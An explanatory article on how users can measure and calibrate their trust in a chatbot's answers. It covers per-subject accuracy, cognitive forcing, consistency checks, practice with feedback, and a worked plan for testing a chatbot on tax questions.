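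Telling people a chatbot's accuracy on each subject can help them predict which answers are wrong, which a single overall figure cannot do. Suppose a chatbot is right on 95% of questions about income tax and 65% of questions about capital gains, and a user asks equal numbers of each. If she knows only the overall rate of 80%, her best possible Brier score is 0.16. If she knows both rates, it improves to 0.1375.

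To give users accuracy figures for a chatbot, someone has to test each new version on each subject. A user has good reason to stop relying on a figure when her own checks contradict it. For example, if a chatbot were right 95% of the time, it would make three or more errors in ten questions only about 1% of the time.

### Answering before the chatbot does

A user who writes down her own answer before reading the chatbot's can compare the two. How much this helps depends on how well she knows the subject. Suppose a chatbot is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and its errors are unrelated to hers. If she is also right 80% of the time, the chatbot is right about 94% of the time when they agree and 50% of the time when they disagree. If she is guessing at random, it is right 80% of the time whether or not they agree, so the comparison doesn't help her.

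| User's own accuracy | Chance the chatbot is right if they agree | Chance it is right if they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 86% | 73% |
| 90% | 97% | 31% |

The expert learns a great deal from a disagreement, while the near-novice should usually still follow the chatbot.

Researchers call measures that interrupt quick acceptance "cognitive forcing". In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues found that such measures, including making people commit to an answer before they saw the AI's, reduced overreliance more than explanations did. People tended to find the most effective ones frustrating, as Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) note in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*.

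Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study of 373 people in which three forcing measures failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The measures were especially ineffective for people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which forcing made people defer to the machine more.

Committing to an answer can also make a mistake harder to abandon. In the quiz tournament run by Gor and colleagues, when one of the two AI systems agreed with a team's wrong first answer, the team failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time, far more often than usual. This gives users a reason to treat a first answer as a guess, and to write "I don't know" when they don't know. In experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, people with access to AI almost stopped admitting ignorance.

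Answering the question before seeing the chatbot's answer takes a user extra time. It doesn't improve her forecast if she gives the chatbot the same chance of being right whether or not it agrees with her.

### Questioning the chatbot

A user can test an AI system with questions she already knows the answers to, which gives her feedback she doesn't get in ordinary use. Finding these questions and marking the replies takes time. The results mislead her if the test questions are easier than her real ones. A perfect score followed by errors in real use is a sign that they were easier.

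A user who doesn't know the answer to a question can start a new conversation and ask it again in different words. Suppose the chatbot's first answer is right 80% of the time, and that it repeats a right answer 95% of the time and a wrong one 60% of the time. A matching second answer then raises the chance that the first was right from 80% to 86%, and a different one lowers it to 33%. Using these probabilities as forecasts, instead of always forecasting 80%, would improve the user's Brier score from 0.16 to about 0.13.

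The evidence that this check helps people is indirect. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* cites earlier work which found that people notice the consistency of a model's answers more than their correctness. People may therefore use mismatched answers well but trust matching ones too much. The user can test how well a match indicates correctness by rephrasing questions that the chatbot is known to get wrong. If it repeats the same errors every time, the check is useless for that subject.

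A user can also ask for the strongest case against an answer. Recchia and colleagues found that reading arguments for both answers improved people's accuracy only where the model was wrong. A capable model can also write a persuasive objection to a right answer, so the check fails if the user's forecasts fall by the same amount for right and wrong answers.

Questions about particular assumptions may be more useful than general doubt. Ghosh and colleagues had 214 people review plans and drafts that GPT-4o had written for five work tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Some people had to identify the assumptions behind each step of the plan, some had to say what would happen if a step changed, some did both exercises, and some did neither. People who only identified assumptions missed the fewest errors and raised the fewest false alarms, and the researchers concluded that this exercise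 was the most effective at reducing overreliance. However, this group missed significantly fewer errors only when compared with the "what if" group, not with people who did neither exercise, so the "what if" questions may have done harm instead.

### Practice with feedback

After a conversation, people can learn from finding out where the system went wrong. Han and colleagues tested this by giving 45 people 16 passages of French speech with English translations by the speech translation program Whisper. Participants could tell from their score on each passage whether they had found the sentences that needed a professional translator.

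People with fluent or intermediate French became better at choosing these sentences, and the intermediate group improved fastest. People with basic French did not learn to choose more precisely. Participants quickly learned to notice incomplete or unnatural English and misheard words, but were slow to notice that a passage's subject mattered. Most of the passages with damaging errors were about sport, and most of the others were about science.

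Some participants also saw a transcript of the French, and others saw highlighting on likely errors.

| Help | Questions answered correctly | Average final score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6% | 46.9 |
| Transcript | 68.0% | 49.8 |
| Highlighted errors | 70.0% | 38.5 |

People who saw the highlighting often sent every highlighted sentence to the professional. This made their final translations more accurate but lost them points, and Han and colleagues conclude that these people learned less about the program. The highlighting also relied on an accurate reference text, which ordinary users would not have.

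Transcripts raised the average score of people with intermediate French from 30.0 to 56.7 but lowered fluent speakers' average from 71.0 to 54.2. Each average comes from only five or six people, so the pattern may be due to chance. No group practised without feedback, so some of the improvement may come from getting used to the scoring.

Gor and colleagues' quiz players also learned from results. Teams could silence an AI teammate that interrupted with wrong answers, a decision that involved predicting its future behaviour. The researchers estimated that these decisions earned 79% of the points that perfect foresight would have earned, although 73% of the decisions came too late. When a team's two AI systems disagreed, teams' rate of picking the right one rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the tournament. The themes changed between rounds, which may explain part of the rise.

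Practice is expensive because someone has to supply the right answers promptly. It has failed if people's forecasts do not improve on new questions.

### Why satisfaction is not evidence of calibration

Designers can also match a chatbot's wording to its internal confidence, add tools for verifying claims, or display the model's internal activations. Asking users whether they like any of these changes is easier than scoring their forecasts of the chatbot's reliability.

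In *Trust by Design*, Hassan, Aboromi and Unkelos-Shpigel (2026) describe a chatbot that responds to students' reflections only with further questions and refuses to give advice. They argue that this Socratic style keeps trust in line with what the system can do. In their pilot, three students talked with the chatbot and a fourth completed only the other activities. On a user-experience questionnaire that runs from −3 to 3, the three averaged 1.50 and the fourth scored 0.

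This result provides no evidence about calibration, because nobody made a forecast and the pilot had no record of right and wrong outputs to compare forecasts with. The ratings also can't show that students preferred the Socratic style to ordinary advice, because no one talked with an ordinary chatbot. One student said that the bot tells people they are thinking correctly whether or not they are. The paper lists this comment as evidence that the bot avoids inflating confidence, but taken literally, the comment suggests that the bot does inflate it.

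People can give worse ratings to methods that work better. Bo and colleagues' participants rated all three modified forms of advice as less helpful than plain advice, including the reminder that improved their choices on the logic questions. Ghosh and colleagues' participants found the "what if" questions more helpful than the questions about assumptions, although people who answered the "what if" questions missed more errors. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites earlier research in which measures that encouraged deliberation reduced overreliance but got worse ratings.

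### A plan for tax questions

Suppose a self-employed gardener wants to know how far to trust a chatbot on tax. He could test it in an afternoon:

1. He lists the subjects he will ask about, such as expenses, pensions and capital gains, and writes 20 questions in roughly the same proportions. He takes the answers from official guidance or from old returns that an accountant has checked. He changes the figures in published examples, because the chatbot may have seen the originals in training.
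2. He asks each question in a new conversation, using his usual settings and giving no hint of the answer.
3. After reading each reply, he writes down the chance that it is right. Only then does he look at the correct answer.
4. He asks each question again in other words and notes whether the two replies agree.
5. He marks the first replies strictly, so that the right rule with the wrong amount counts as wrong.

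Suppose 18 of the 20 replies are right. The observed rate is 90%, but true rates from about 68% to 99% are compatible with this result. A chatbot with a true rate below 68% would get 18 or more right less than 2.5% of the time, and one with a true rate above 99% would get 18 or fewer right less than 2.5% of the time. Asking more questions narrows the range, but slowly.

| Right answers | Range of plausible true rates |
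|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 55% to almost 100% |
| 18 of 20 | 68% to 99% |
| 45 of 50 | 78% to 97% |
| 90 of 100 | 82% to 95% |

Twenty test questions are a sensible start. They are enough to rule out a chatbot that is right only 60% of the time, but not to distinguish 85% accuracy from 95%. Any accuracy range estimated from them also assumes that the user's real questions will resemble the test questions.

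A user who has seen a system answer 18 of 20 test questions correctly can estimate the chance that its next answer will be right by adding one to the number of right answers and two to the number of questions. This gives 19 ÷ 22, or 86%, which is the correct forecast if he considered every success rate equally likely before the test. On the same assumption, the chance that the next five answers will all be right is only about 51%.

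He can conclude much less about each subject. If he asked five questions about pensions and the chatbot got all five right, its true accuracy on pensions could still be as low as 48%. If both errors were about capital gains, he should ask more questions about that subject before relying on the chatbot for it.

A user's own forecasts show whether he can spot the AI's errors. If the only two wrong replies out of 20 got his two lowest forecasts, he probably can, since chance would produce that result only once in 190 times. If he gave them the same 90% as the rest, he should use the AI's overall accuracy rate as his forecast for every answer.

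Finally, he can compare the cost of errors with the cost of checking. If acting on a wrong answer would cost him £300, relying on the chatbot at an error rate of 14% would cost about £41 per question. Looking up the official guidance takes £5 of his time and would catch 90% of the errors, so it is worthwhile if the chatbot is wrong more than about 2% of the time. Asking an accountant instead, at £50 per question, is worthwhile only if the chatbot is wrong more than one time in six, and 20 questions are too few to tell whether it is. He could reasonably look up every answer and pay the accountant only when the guidance is unclear or the chatbot's two replies disagree. He will need a new set of questions when the tax rules or the chatbot changes.
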